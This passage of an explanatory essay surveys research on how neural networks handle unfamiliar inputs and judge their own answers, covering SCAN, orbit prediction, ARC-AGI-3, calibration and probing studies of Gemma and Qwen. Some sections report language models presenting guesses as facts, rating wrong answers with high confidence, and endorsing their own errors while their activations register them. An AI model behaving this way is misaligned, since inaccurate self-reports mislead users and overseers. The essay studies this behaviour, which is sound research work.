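The two findings are compatible. In Hein and colleagues' formula, the score is α(*v_k* · *x*) + *a_k*. Scaling up the input increases α, so the first term dominates and confidence rises. Blurring a photograph or redrawing it as a sketch tends to reduce the match between the input and the weights, so the constant *a_k* dominates instead. Confidence therefore depends on whether the unfamiliar input still strongly activates the features the network learned, not simply on how strange it looks to a person.

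Kang and colleagues' exceptions fit this account. Adversarial images, which have small changes designed to fool a network, produced larger activations than normal images and outputs further from the constant. The same happened when a network estimated people's ages from photographs of faces with added speckled noise. Its estimates rose with the noise, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. But the researchers could not say in general which shifts would produce the drift.

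The drift can make a network more cautious if its designers choose a suitable loss. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for a blind guess is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network whose predictions have drifted to the constant will abstain. This network abstained more often as the images became less like its training data. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training.

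### New combinations of familiar parts

An input can also be unfamiliar because it combines familiar parts in a new way. Someone who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks can do the same. These networks process a sequence one word at a time and carry activations forward from each step to the next. The test used SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump left" and "walk twice", each of which the network had to translate into a sequence of actions.

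When Lake and Baroni chose the test commands at random, the best network got 99.8% right. Another network reached about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands. But when they trained networks on commands that required up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that required more, the best network got only 20.8% right. Giving it the correct length of each answer raised this to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

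In a third test, training included the word "jump" only by itself, along with full sets of commands for "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. When "turn left" was the isolated command, the best score was 90.3%. The difference seems to come from the training outputs, which included the action of turning left for many other commands, such as "walk left", but the action of jumping only for "jump".

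A single isolated word may give a network little basis for treating jumping like walking, so Lake and Baroni added a few combined "jump" commands to the training data. With eight of them, the network got 38.3% of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. A network that had learned the rule "translate *x*, then repeat it" would not have needed so many. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that even success on SCAN would not necessarily demonstrate strong generalisation.

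Lake and Baroni had suggested training networks on many learning problems with similar underlying rules. In 2023 they reported success with this approach, which they called meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a transformer on a long series of small problems, each with a few example commands and their translations, plus a new command to translate. Word meanings changed from problem to problem, so storing the meaning of "jump" in the weights would not have helped. The network had to infer each meaning from the examples and combine it with others, a form of in-context learning.

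After this training, the network translated nearly all the new "jump" commands correctly. So an ordinary transformer can learn a general way of combining words, but it learned this one because every training problem required it. Training had made words with new meanings familiar to it, but the network still failed when the answers were longer than those it had practiced on.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

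Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their paths. Isaac Newton later derived those paths from a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits as accurately as Kepler did also learns something like Newton's law.

They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on the orbits of 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to give the strength of the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

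*F* ∝ *m₁m₂* / *r*²

where *m₁* and *m₂* are the masses of the two bodies and *r* is the distance between them. Finally, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's answers. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m₁*)), in which the distance plays no part. When the researchers did the same with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

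A small planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit, and the network could not have worked out the mass from the positions, so the test may seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two force values from each test system in the further training. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body's motion depends on both masses. The second network's answers gave *F* ∝ *m₁* / exp(*r*), which is also wrong.

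The exact formulas may not mean much, since a search for a formula will return one even if the answers follow no simple law. Vafa and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a more direct test. They trained copies of the network on 100 small datasets in which the right output was a simple function of the masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different physical states and different outputs for similar ones.

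Networks trained on the board game Othello picked a legal move as their top choice about 90% of the time or more. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The network had kept the information it needed to predict moves and lost some other information about the board, much as Hinton's family-tree network did not encode the first person's sex.

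*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers do learn a Newtonian model of orbits if their design includes a few general assumptions, such as that space is smooth and that the next position depends mainly on recent ones. Vafa and colleagues, whose transformer didn't learn one, had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in the input showed which tokens stood for neighbouring places. None of the assumptions is about gravity, but they make its law easier to learn than a collection of partial rules.

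### Is chain-of-thought reasoning a mirage?

Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. In principle this could help with unfamiliar problems, because each step may be familiar even if the whole problem is not. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that chain of thought works only on problems close to the training data.

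The researchers trained small models from scratch on strings of letters to control exactly what the models learned. One operation moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model has to write the intermediate string before the final one.

The models got every problem right when their training had included the combination of operations. When they had been trained on both operations but not on that combination, they got 0.01% of problems completely right. In some of these tests the intermediate steps were correct and almost all the final answers were wrong, while in others it was the reverse. The two operations above produce CCYRN from APPLE in either order, so a model trained on only one order reached the right answer for the other through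 the wrong intermediate string. After training on four-letter strings, the models also failed on strings of three or five letters, and sometimes added or dropped letters to get back to four.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. Leaving aside a term that shrinks as the training data grow, it gives

test loss ≤ training loss + 2*B*Δ

where *B* is the largest possible loss and Δ measures the difference between the training and test inputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem guarantees good results when Δ is small, but it does not predict bad results when Δ is large. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least *B*, which no loss can exceed anyway. The case for failure therefore rests on the experiments.

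Sean Goedecke replied in a blog post that such a toy example can't support broad conclusions about reasoning models. He thinks reasoning probably requires language, and the small models had learned only to manipulate letters. Zhao and colleagues also trained two existing language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, on their letter problems and saw similar trends. Size alone therefore doesn't fix the problem, but the experiment still tests only what models learn from a narrow exercise.

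A model quickly learned the missing combination when a further round of training included it as only about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues see this as a sign that performance depends heavily on similar examples in training. It could equally mean that the model already had most of what it needed.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) provides a counterexample. It trained a transformer on problems of at most four steps, rewarding correct final answers. The transformer then solved longer problems, in tests that went up to 11 steps. The rest of the paper's title adds a condition, "only with the right data". Together the two experiments suggest that chain of thought can help a model generalize beyond its training examples but doesn't guarantee it.

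The claim about chain of thought is also hard to test on commercial models, whose training data are secret. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no one can measure how much a given question differs from those data. Without such a measure, one could explain any success by saying the training data must have contained something similar.

### Games with unknown rules

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began, are meant to avoid this problem by using puzzles that models are unlikely to have seen. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a model must find the rule behind a few example grids. The best models solved about 3% of its tasks in May 2025. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

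ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out by experimenting what the actions do and what the goal is. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines the score for each completed level as the square of

human actions / AI actions

so a model that takes 100 actions where the human reference took 10 scores 1%. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players, and a model gains nothing by beating it. Low scores can therefore hide a good deal of success. A model that finished every level in three times as many actions as the reference would score only 11%.

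| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports the 100% in November. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) gives that month's scores on the standard setup in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

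During a game, the standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's private reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it gets too long. The effect was already visible in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on those games.

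ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing models because it treats them all alike. OpenAI points out that its models are trained and normally run with their earlier reasoning available. Removing that reasoning therefore adds a second distribution shift to that of the unfamiliar game. The adapted score better indicates whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because the standard score also depends on how well the model takes notes.

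Under either setup, the results contradict any general claim that frozen networks can't cope with new rules. GPT-6 Astra's weights didn't change during each game, so whatever it learned about the game was in its input and activations. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

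Good scores are weaker evidence of what the models learned in training, which could be a general method for discovering rules or a large stock of game mechanics to try in turn. The orbit-predicting network shows that a model can make near-perfect predictions without learning the law that produced the data. GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules and positions in its own compact notation, so it probably represents each game's rules in some form. But its notes don't describe how it found those rules.

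The games may also resemble Opus 5's training data, because Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On a private test by Guanghan Ning, described in The Decoder, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.

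## Can a network judge whether its own answer is right?

A network will sometimes give wrong answers on new inputs, so it would help if it could detect its own mistakes. Its output probabilities are the most obvious measure of its confidence, though Hein and colleagues' digit classifier could assign high confidence to random noise. Confidence can be too high or too low overall, or it can fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, and researchers use different measures for these two problems.

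### Calibration and AUROC

Calibration is the match between a network's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A perfectly calibrated network is right on 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 60% of those it gives with 60% confidence, and so on. A network that gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75 right is overconfident by 15 percentage points.

To get a single number, researchers group answers by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight. If the same network gives another 100 answers with 60% confidence and 55 are right, the gaps are 15 and 5 points. The expected calibration error is then 10 points, or 0.10.

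If 75% of a network's answers are right and it states 75% confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no help in choosing which answers to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the fraction of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. For example, if two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60% and two wrong ones have 70% and 50%, three of the four pairs are in the right order, all except the 60% and 70% pair, so the AUROC is 0.75. The network that always states 75% gets 0.5, the same as guessing, because every pair is a tie.

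AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their values. Dividing all four confidences by ten would leave it at 0.75, although the calibration would be terrible. AUROC also depends on what the scores are supposed to predict. Confidence might predict very well whether a network will stand by its answer but only poorly whether the answer is right.

### Why the chosen answer always looks best

Suppose a language model has to name the capital of Australia and gives Sydney a probability of 50%, Canberra 40% and Melbourne 10%. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, it answers "Sydney". Confidence based on these same probabilities is a first-order signal. Checking the probabilities again can only confirm the choice, because the model would already have given any answer with a higher probability.

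A first-order signal can still show that an answer is risky. A program could flag every answer with a probability below 60%, and a top answer at 30% is more likely wrong than right. But if the model gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra as Australia's capital, the signal can't rank Canberra above Sydney. It also gives no warning when the model is confidently wrong.

A second-order signal is a partly independent evaluation of the network's answer, so it can disagree with that answer. The distinction between first-order and second-order signals comes from research on how people and animals make decisions. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may say "Sydney" and then, on hearing it, recognise that it is wrong.

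Something similar could happen in a language model even though its weights never change. While producing the answer, the model has only the question to work from. Once the answer is in the text, attention can compare it with the question, and this different calculation may favour Canberra.

### Networks that bet on other networks

Cleeremans and colleagues created a second-order signal in 2007 by adding a second network. Their first network recognised digits from seven inputs, like the segments of a digital watch, and had 100 hidden units and ten outputs. The second network took the activations of those hidden units as input, passed them through 100 hidden units of its own, and output a high or a low bet. A bet was good if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one.

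The two networks trained together for 200 sweeps. At first the digit network got most digits wrong, and the second network mostly bet low. Later the digit network was mostly right, and the second network bet high. Around the 40th sweep, when half the digits were right, only half the bets were good.

The second network did no better than chance at that middle point, which is the hardest test because always betting low and always betting high both fail there. Its bets improved afterwards, and Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that the bets had begun to depend on signs of error in the hidden activations. But the digit network was improving too, so always betting high would also have produced more and more good bets.

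Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010), in *Know thyself*, simulated three experiments in which people bet on their own decisions. One involved a patient with blindsight, who could locate objects he was not aware of seeing but bet poorly on his answers. In another, people judged whether strings of letters followed an artificial grammar they had picked up without learning its rules.

For the grammar task, the first network learned to reproduce its input, and the second network received the difference between the first network's input and output. The researchers first used random patterns to train the second network to bet high when the output matched the input and low when it didn't. Then they froze its weights, reset the first network and trained the first network on the grammar. The second network's ability to bet carried over to the new material.

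After long training, the first network judged 98% of the strings correctly, and 65% of the bets were good. This was a poor betting strategy, since always betting high would have given 98%. But the bets were still informative: they were high for about 65% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, an AUROC of about 0.70, though this estimate rests on few errors. The method also relies on a task in which the output should copy the input, so that any mismatch reveals a mistake. It would not work for a question about Australia, because comparing the answer "Sydney" with the question doesn't show whether the answer is right.

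The third simulation was closer to the digit experiment. The first network chose between four decks of cards, and the second read its hidden units and bet on whether the card would win. When the second network learned slowly, its bets improved later than the first network's choices, as happened in people. Pasquali and colleagues did not think this design met Clark and Karmiloff-Smith's challenge. The second network depended directly on the first one's internal states and task, so they judged that the knowledge was still "in" the system without being available "for" it.

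All these networks also needed outside feedback to learn what a good bet was. This feedback came from the correct labels in the digit experiment and from wins and losses in the card game. The second network learned what errors look like from cases already marked for it.

### Language models that grade themselves

A language model can assess an answer without a second network if a person puts the answer in a prompt and asks about it. Early models gave little reason to trust these assessments. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) found in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* that the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were poorly calibrated on question answering.

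Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported much better results for Anthropic's models, the largest of which had 52 billion weights. The large models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and calibration generally improved with size. Calibration became much worse when "none of the above" replaced the last option. That option requires a model to judge whether each of the other answers is right instead of only comparing them.

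They then had the models answer open questions and judge their own answers. Each prompt gave the model the question and its proposed answer, with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The probability of "True" could differ from the probability with which the model had generated the answer, so this test allowed for a second-order signal. Without worked examples in the prompt, the probabilities of "True" were poorly calibrated and typically close to 50%. With 20 examples they became reasonably calibrated, and answers that the largest model rated above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general.

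Models of every size judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. One likely reason is that a model's own wrong answers are the ones it rates as plausible. Showing a model several of its attempts at the same question improved its judgement on tasks with short answers, but helped less with long answers such as computer programs.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they could answer it. They added a new output and trained it, together with the rest of the model, on trivia questions that the model had attempted 30 times each. If 20 attempts were right, the question appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and ten times with "I don't know". On new trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.864. On tasks outside its training, it ranged from 0.928 for arithmetic down to 0.606 for LAMBADA,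 in which the model completes a passage. Adding three more kinds of task to the training, including LAMBADA, raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853.

The new output might have learned which questions are hard for any model rather than which ones this model could answer. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other's. Like the betting network, this method needed the right answers to produce its training labels.

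In a brief additional experiment, models further trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated. Dividing their output scores by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The models' confidence was still informative, but the further training had made it too extreme.

### Why a model might guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading language models encourages overconfidence. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore scores *p* points on average, which is better than abstaining however small *p* is.

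Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One abstains on the remaining 30, and the other guesses and gets three of them right. On a test that counts only correct answers, the guesser wins by 73 to 70, although it has made 27 false statements. Developers who select and train models to do well on such tests will favour models that guess.

Kang and colleagues' rewards gave one point for a right answer and deducted four for a wrong one. A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* − 4(1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. With this penalty, a model has to estimate *p* to maximise its score.

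Kalai and colleagues trace some errors to an earlier stage, when the model learns to imitate text. They treat the model as a judge that accepts any statement whose probability is above a certain threshold, and test this judge on an equal mix of valid statements and errors. They prove that, roughly,

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × rate of errors in judging

The full inequality subtracts two terms from the right-hand side. They are small if there are many more possible errors than valid statements and if the model is calibrated in a certain sense. Birthdays meet the first condition because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. They also follow no pattern, so a model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

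Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases, but the usual grading discourages it. When asked for Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

The argument about grading explains why a model would present a guess as a fact, but the model may still have an internal sign that it is guessing. A student who bluffs in an exam gets the same marks as one who is sincerely mistaken, but usually knows they are bluffing.

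### Confidence forms before anyone asks for it

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues looked for such a sign in Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion weights (*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, March 2026). The model answered trivia questions, then rated its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The rating prompt contained the question and answer, then a line break, then the request for a rating. Because attention can't read later tokens, the activations at the line break could reflect the question and answer but not the request.

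Steering these activations changed the later rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. Steering at the last token of the prompt also changed the rating, but most strongly in layers 30–35. This suggests that the model evaluates the answer at the line break and retrieves the result later. Attention-blocking experiments supported this interpretation. When the researchers blocked the last token from attending directly to the question and answer, the rating changed no more often than in a control test. With a shorter prompt, blocking it from attending to the line break had a clear effect.

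The activations at the line break might have encoded the answer's content rather than an evaluation of it. To test this, the researchers replaced them with activations from a different question. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised the low-confidence answer's rating. These changes were larger than those caused by swaps between equally confident answers, so the activations carried some information about confidence that did not depend on the question.

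The model's confidence rating reflected more than the signal that produced its answer. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Interventions at the token just before the answer, where the model produces the answer's first word, did not change the rating.

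### Predicting which errors the model will flag

In April, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the same activations help a model detect its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without writing any reasoning and got 75.5% right. The researchers then gave it each question again with its own answer, asked whether that answer was correct (yes or no), and had it answer a second time.

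The model labeled 98% of its right answers as correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. It flagged only about 540 of its 1,764 errors. Roughly five out of six of the answers it flagged were wrong.

The model was much better at rejecting wrong answers written by another model than its own. On a smaller set of questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible alternatives, 11% of clearly wrong ones and 2% of answers from an unrelated field. This need not mean that the model favours its own work, because its own errors all come from questions it couldn't answer. The other wrong answers were also paired with questions it could answer, which makes them easier to reject.

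The researchers tried to predict which of its wrong answers the model would flag. The probabilities of the answer's tokens were nearly useless, and even combined with the model's stated confidence they gave an AUROC of only 0.715. A linear probe on the activations at the line break reached 0.958, which means that, given one error the model would flag and one it would endorse, the probe ranked them correctly about 96% of the time.

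This figure measures how well the activations predict the model's verdict, not how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, since every answer in this comparison was wrong. The high score is also less surprising because the model's yes or no depends on these activations. Still, the line break came before the request to check the answer, so the verdict was largely determined before the request appeared.

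Stated confidence, a second-order signal, predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for token probabilities. It was therefore no better a predictor overall, but it was useful because it could be low for an answer that the model had produced with a high probability.

The correctness signal also seems to depend on the particular answer, not just the difficulty of the question. The researchers had the model attempt each question 20 times to estimate how reliably it could produce the right answer, then trained another probe to predict this reliability from the same activations. The two probes' directions were almost exactly perpendicular.

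### A second attempt

When Gemma answered again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. About a third of these changes produced the right answer.

Greedy decoding rules out lucky sampling as the source of the gain, but some of the gain may come from the model having more space to reason rather than from self-evaluation. The first prompt had forbidden reasoning, while the second answers were usually longer and often included it.

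The activations only weakly indicated which errors the model could fix. Among the 856 wrong answers that the model changed, its stated confidence and other outward measures together could not predict which changes would succeed (AUROC 0.475). The probe scored 0.614, which is reliably above chance but means that it misordered nearly four in ten pairs of a successful and an unsuccessful change. Kumaran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents whether it has the knowledge to correct itself, but if it does, the probe recovers little of that information.

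The result was somewhat stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller model, at 0.679. It reached 0.862 when Gemma had to classify one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither. That task has three possible answers, so rejecting one leaves two. A probe trained to detect fixable errors on one of Gemma's two tasks was nearly useless on the other, which suggests that the model has no general signal for errors it can fix.

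### Testing what the activations do

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Kumaran and colleagues also intervened on the activations in 1,000 trials. They measured the effect with *d′*, which compares how often the model outputs "yes" for right answers and for wrong ones. A *d′* of zero means the two rates are equal.

The experiment first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other trials to remove information about what the answer was. It then restored the original activations at one position in one layer at a time.

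| Activations | *d′* |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.17 |
| Answer tokens averaged | 0.09 |
| Answer tokens averaged, line break restored in layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Answer tokens averaged, token after the line break restored | about 0.09 |

Restoring the line break alone recovered about 74% of the model's ability to detect errors. Restoring the next token had no effect, although a probe could predict the verdict from that token too, so the model seems to have used the information only at the line break.

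In the opposite test, the researchers checked whether the model needs the line break. When they left the answer intact and averaged only the activations at the line break, *d′* hardly changed. In layer 27, averaging the activations at the last token of the answer reduced *d′* to 0.82, and averaging them at both positions reduced it to 0.31. The two positions therefore seem to hold overlapping copies of the evaluation, much as GPT-2 small had backup heads for finding a name.

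The restored line break may also have brought back some information about the answer, which later layers could have used to make a new judgment. The swaps in the March study are evidence against this, because activations from an unrelated question still shifted the rating in the expected direction. But those swaps tested confidence ratings, not yes-or-no verdicts. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same overall pattern in the April tests.

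### Confidence in an answer, or commitment to it?

A later study suggests that this internal evaluation has less to do with correctness than the word "confidence" implies. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), Kumaran had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to an imaginary user or say "I don't know". Kumaran didn't tell the models about this choice until they had given their ratings.

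Stated confidence predicted the later choice better than whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. The gap was about the same in models that write out a chain of thought. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Just before the answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of this information appeared only after the model had answered.

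Such a gap could arise even if confidence were purely an estimate of correctness. If a model gives every answer it rates above 70% and withholds the rest, its ratings perfectly predict which answers it gives, with an AUROC of 1, however poorly they predict which answers are correct.

To rule this out, Kumaran took four models that answered without a chain of thought and removed from their stated confidence the part that their answer probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the choice (median AUROC 0.64) but no longer predicted correctness (0.49). When Kumaran reversed the procedure, the remainder of the answer probabilities still predicted correctness (0.69). In Gemma 4, steering along a direction specific to stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answer.

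Kumaran concludes that stated confidence mainly reflects a readiness to commit. The same results could also arise if a model's estimate of its own correctness contained errors that affected both its rating and its choice. The remainder would then still predict the choice and not the truth, just as a person who is sincerely mistaken will report high confidence and stand by the answer. On either reading, a high rating is better evidence that the model will stand by its answer than that the answer is right. Such a self-report, like introspective reports in general, may also describe something other than the internal state behind it.

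### How much of the 1993 charge remains?

No part of Hinton's network could use the signs of uncertainty in its outputs. In Gemma, the evaluation of an answer affects the confidence rating and the yes-or-no verdict, and the verdict strongly predicts whether the model changes its answer. No one had to add an output or train a second network to place bets, as Cleeremans and colleagues did. In this limited sense, information about Gemma's answers is available to the model itself, which Clark and Karmiloff-Smith said was not true of networks.

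The origin of the evaluation is less clear. Kumaran and colleagues describe the arrangement as spontaneous, and they gave the model no labels marking its answers right or wrong. But its earlier training surely included many examples of people checking and correcting answers, and may have rewarded it for doing the same. Dennett would have expected something like this, since he thought a habit of commenting in words comes before understanding.

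Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had in mind a network working on one piece of knowledge separately from the rest, and the evaluation still falls well short of that. A sign that "Sydney" is probably wrong doesn't identify which association in the weights produced it, and the weak signal for fixable errors suggests that it often doesn't lead to "Canberra" either. For the two-thirds of its errors that Gemma labeled correct, the evaluation at the line break mostly indicated that the answer was right.

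## Why do networks miss errors that their activations register?

Gemma labelled two-thirds of its wrong trivia answers as correct. With trivia, it is hard to tell whether a model overlooked a mistake or never knew the right answer. Simple arithmetic largely avoids this problem, because researchers can first check that the model can do the sum.

### Checking that two numbers match

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four language models on short word problems with worked solutions. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The models had to continue the phrase "The above reasoning is" with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers created errors by replacing one or both 13s with another number. A model passed only if it rejected the flawed solution and accepted the correct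 one.

| Model | Wrong sum only ("5 + 8 = 16", 13 apples) | Same mistake twice ("5 + 8 = 16", 16 apples) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 41.0% |

All four models always produced the right sum when the text stopped at the equals sign. They could add 5 and 8, but apparently did not use the result to judge the solution.

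Bertolazzi and colleagues had predicted this failure from the models' circuits, which they found with a faster approximation of activation patching. In each model, less than 0.1% of the connections accounted for nearly all of the error detection. Many of these connections were in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. Some attention heads there, which the researchers call consistency heads, attended strongly from a digit of the final number to the matching digit of the sum. With 16 and 13, they linked the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. These heads can detect that two written numbers differ without computing the sum, so they cannot detect the error when both are 16.

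The researchers tested the heads' influence by copying into them the attention patterns from a solution whose numbers did not match. Changing two to six heads was enough to make the models reject many more of the repeated mistakes. However, the researchers had to multiply the copied patterns by 3.1 to 3.4, so the intervention was stronger than anything in the original run. It shows that the heads can control the verdict, but it did not make the models check the sum.

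### A sum that arrives too late

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the consistency heads that the researchers patched are in layers 12 and 13 of 28, but a linear probe could recover the correct sum only from higher layers. Later layers can't pass results back to earlier ones within a forward pass, so these heads compare the written numbers before the model has computed the correct sum.

Bertolazzi and colleagues added the layer 22 activations at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. For "16", the late layers at the 1 have presumably computed that the next digit should be 3. Adding their activations at the 6 makes this information available early enough for the middle layers to compare the two digits. Accuracy on repeated mistakes rose by about 81 percentage points, and accuracy on single mistakes did not fall much. Similar interventions greatly helped two of the other models,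 but Llama-3.2-3B improved only modestly.

Timing doesn't explain all the results. The probe had some success in the middle layers of both Phi-3-Mini, which did best on repeated mistakes, and Qwen-2.5-Math, which did worst. A transformer could also check for errors late, by using late attention heads at the end of the prompt to read the late activations at the sum, but these models don't seem to have learned to do this.

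The test was also narrow. It used only single-digit additions, the mistakes came from templates rather than the models, and the models had to judge without writing anything first. A model that wrote out "5 + 8 = 13" before judging would have had the right sum in its text, where its early layers could read it.

### The right digit behind a wrong answer

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a model's own mistakes. They collected 800 additions of three-digit numbers, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong, and trained probes on the model's activations at the equals sign. In the late layers, some probes recovered the first digit the model was about to write, and others recovered the correct first digit, both with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore usually contained information about the correct digit even when Gemma was about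 to write a wrong one.

The probes do not seem to be doing the addition themselves, although a probe could in principle. In layer 5, probes could read the digits of both input numbers with 88–100% accuracy, but they could not reliably recover the sum until much later layers. Sun and colleagues concluded that the late layers contain partial, noisy information about the right sum, which the model does not fully decode in its output. Timing is a less likely explanation here, because the information is present in the last few layers.

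*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure with facts. In work by Gekhman and colleagues, a model's activations ranked the correct answer highest, yet the model consistently failed to give it.

### Hidden errors or hard problems?

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for signs of error in longer solutions. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B had to calculate how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It correctly calculated 260 litres a day but multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while a linear probe on its activations put the probability of an error at 93%.

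On 200 mathematics problems, the probe predicted whether this model's solutions were wrong with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. On average, the model rated its confidence 4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones.

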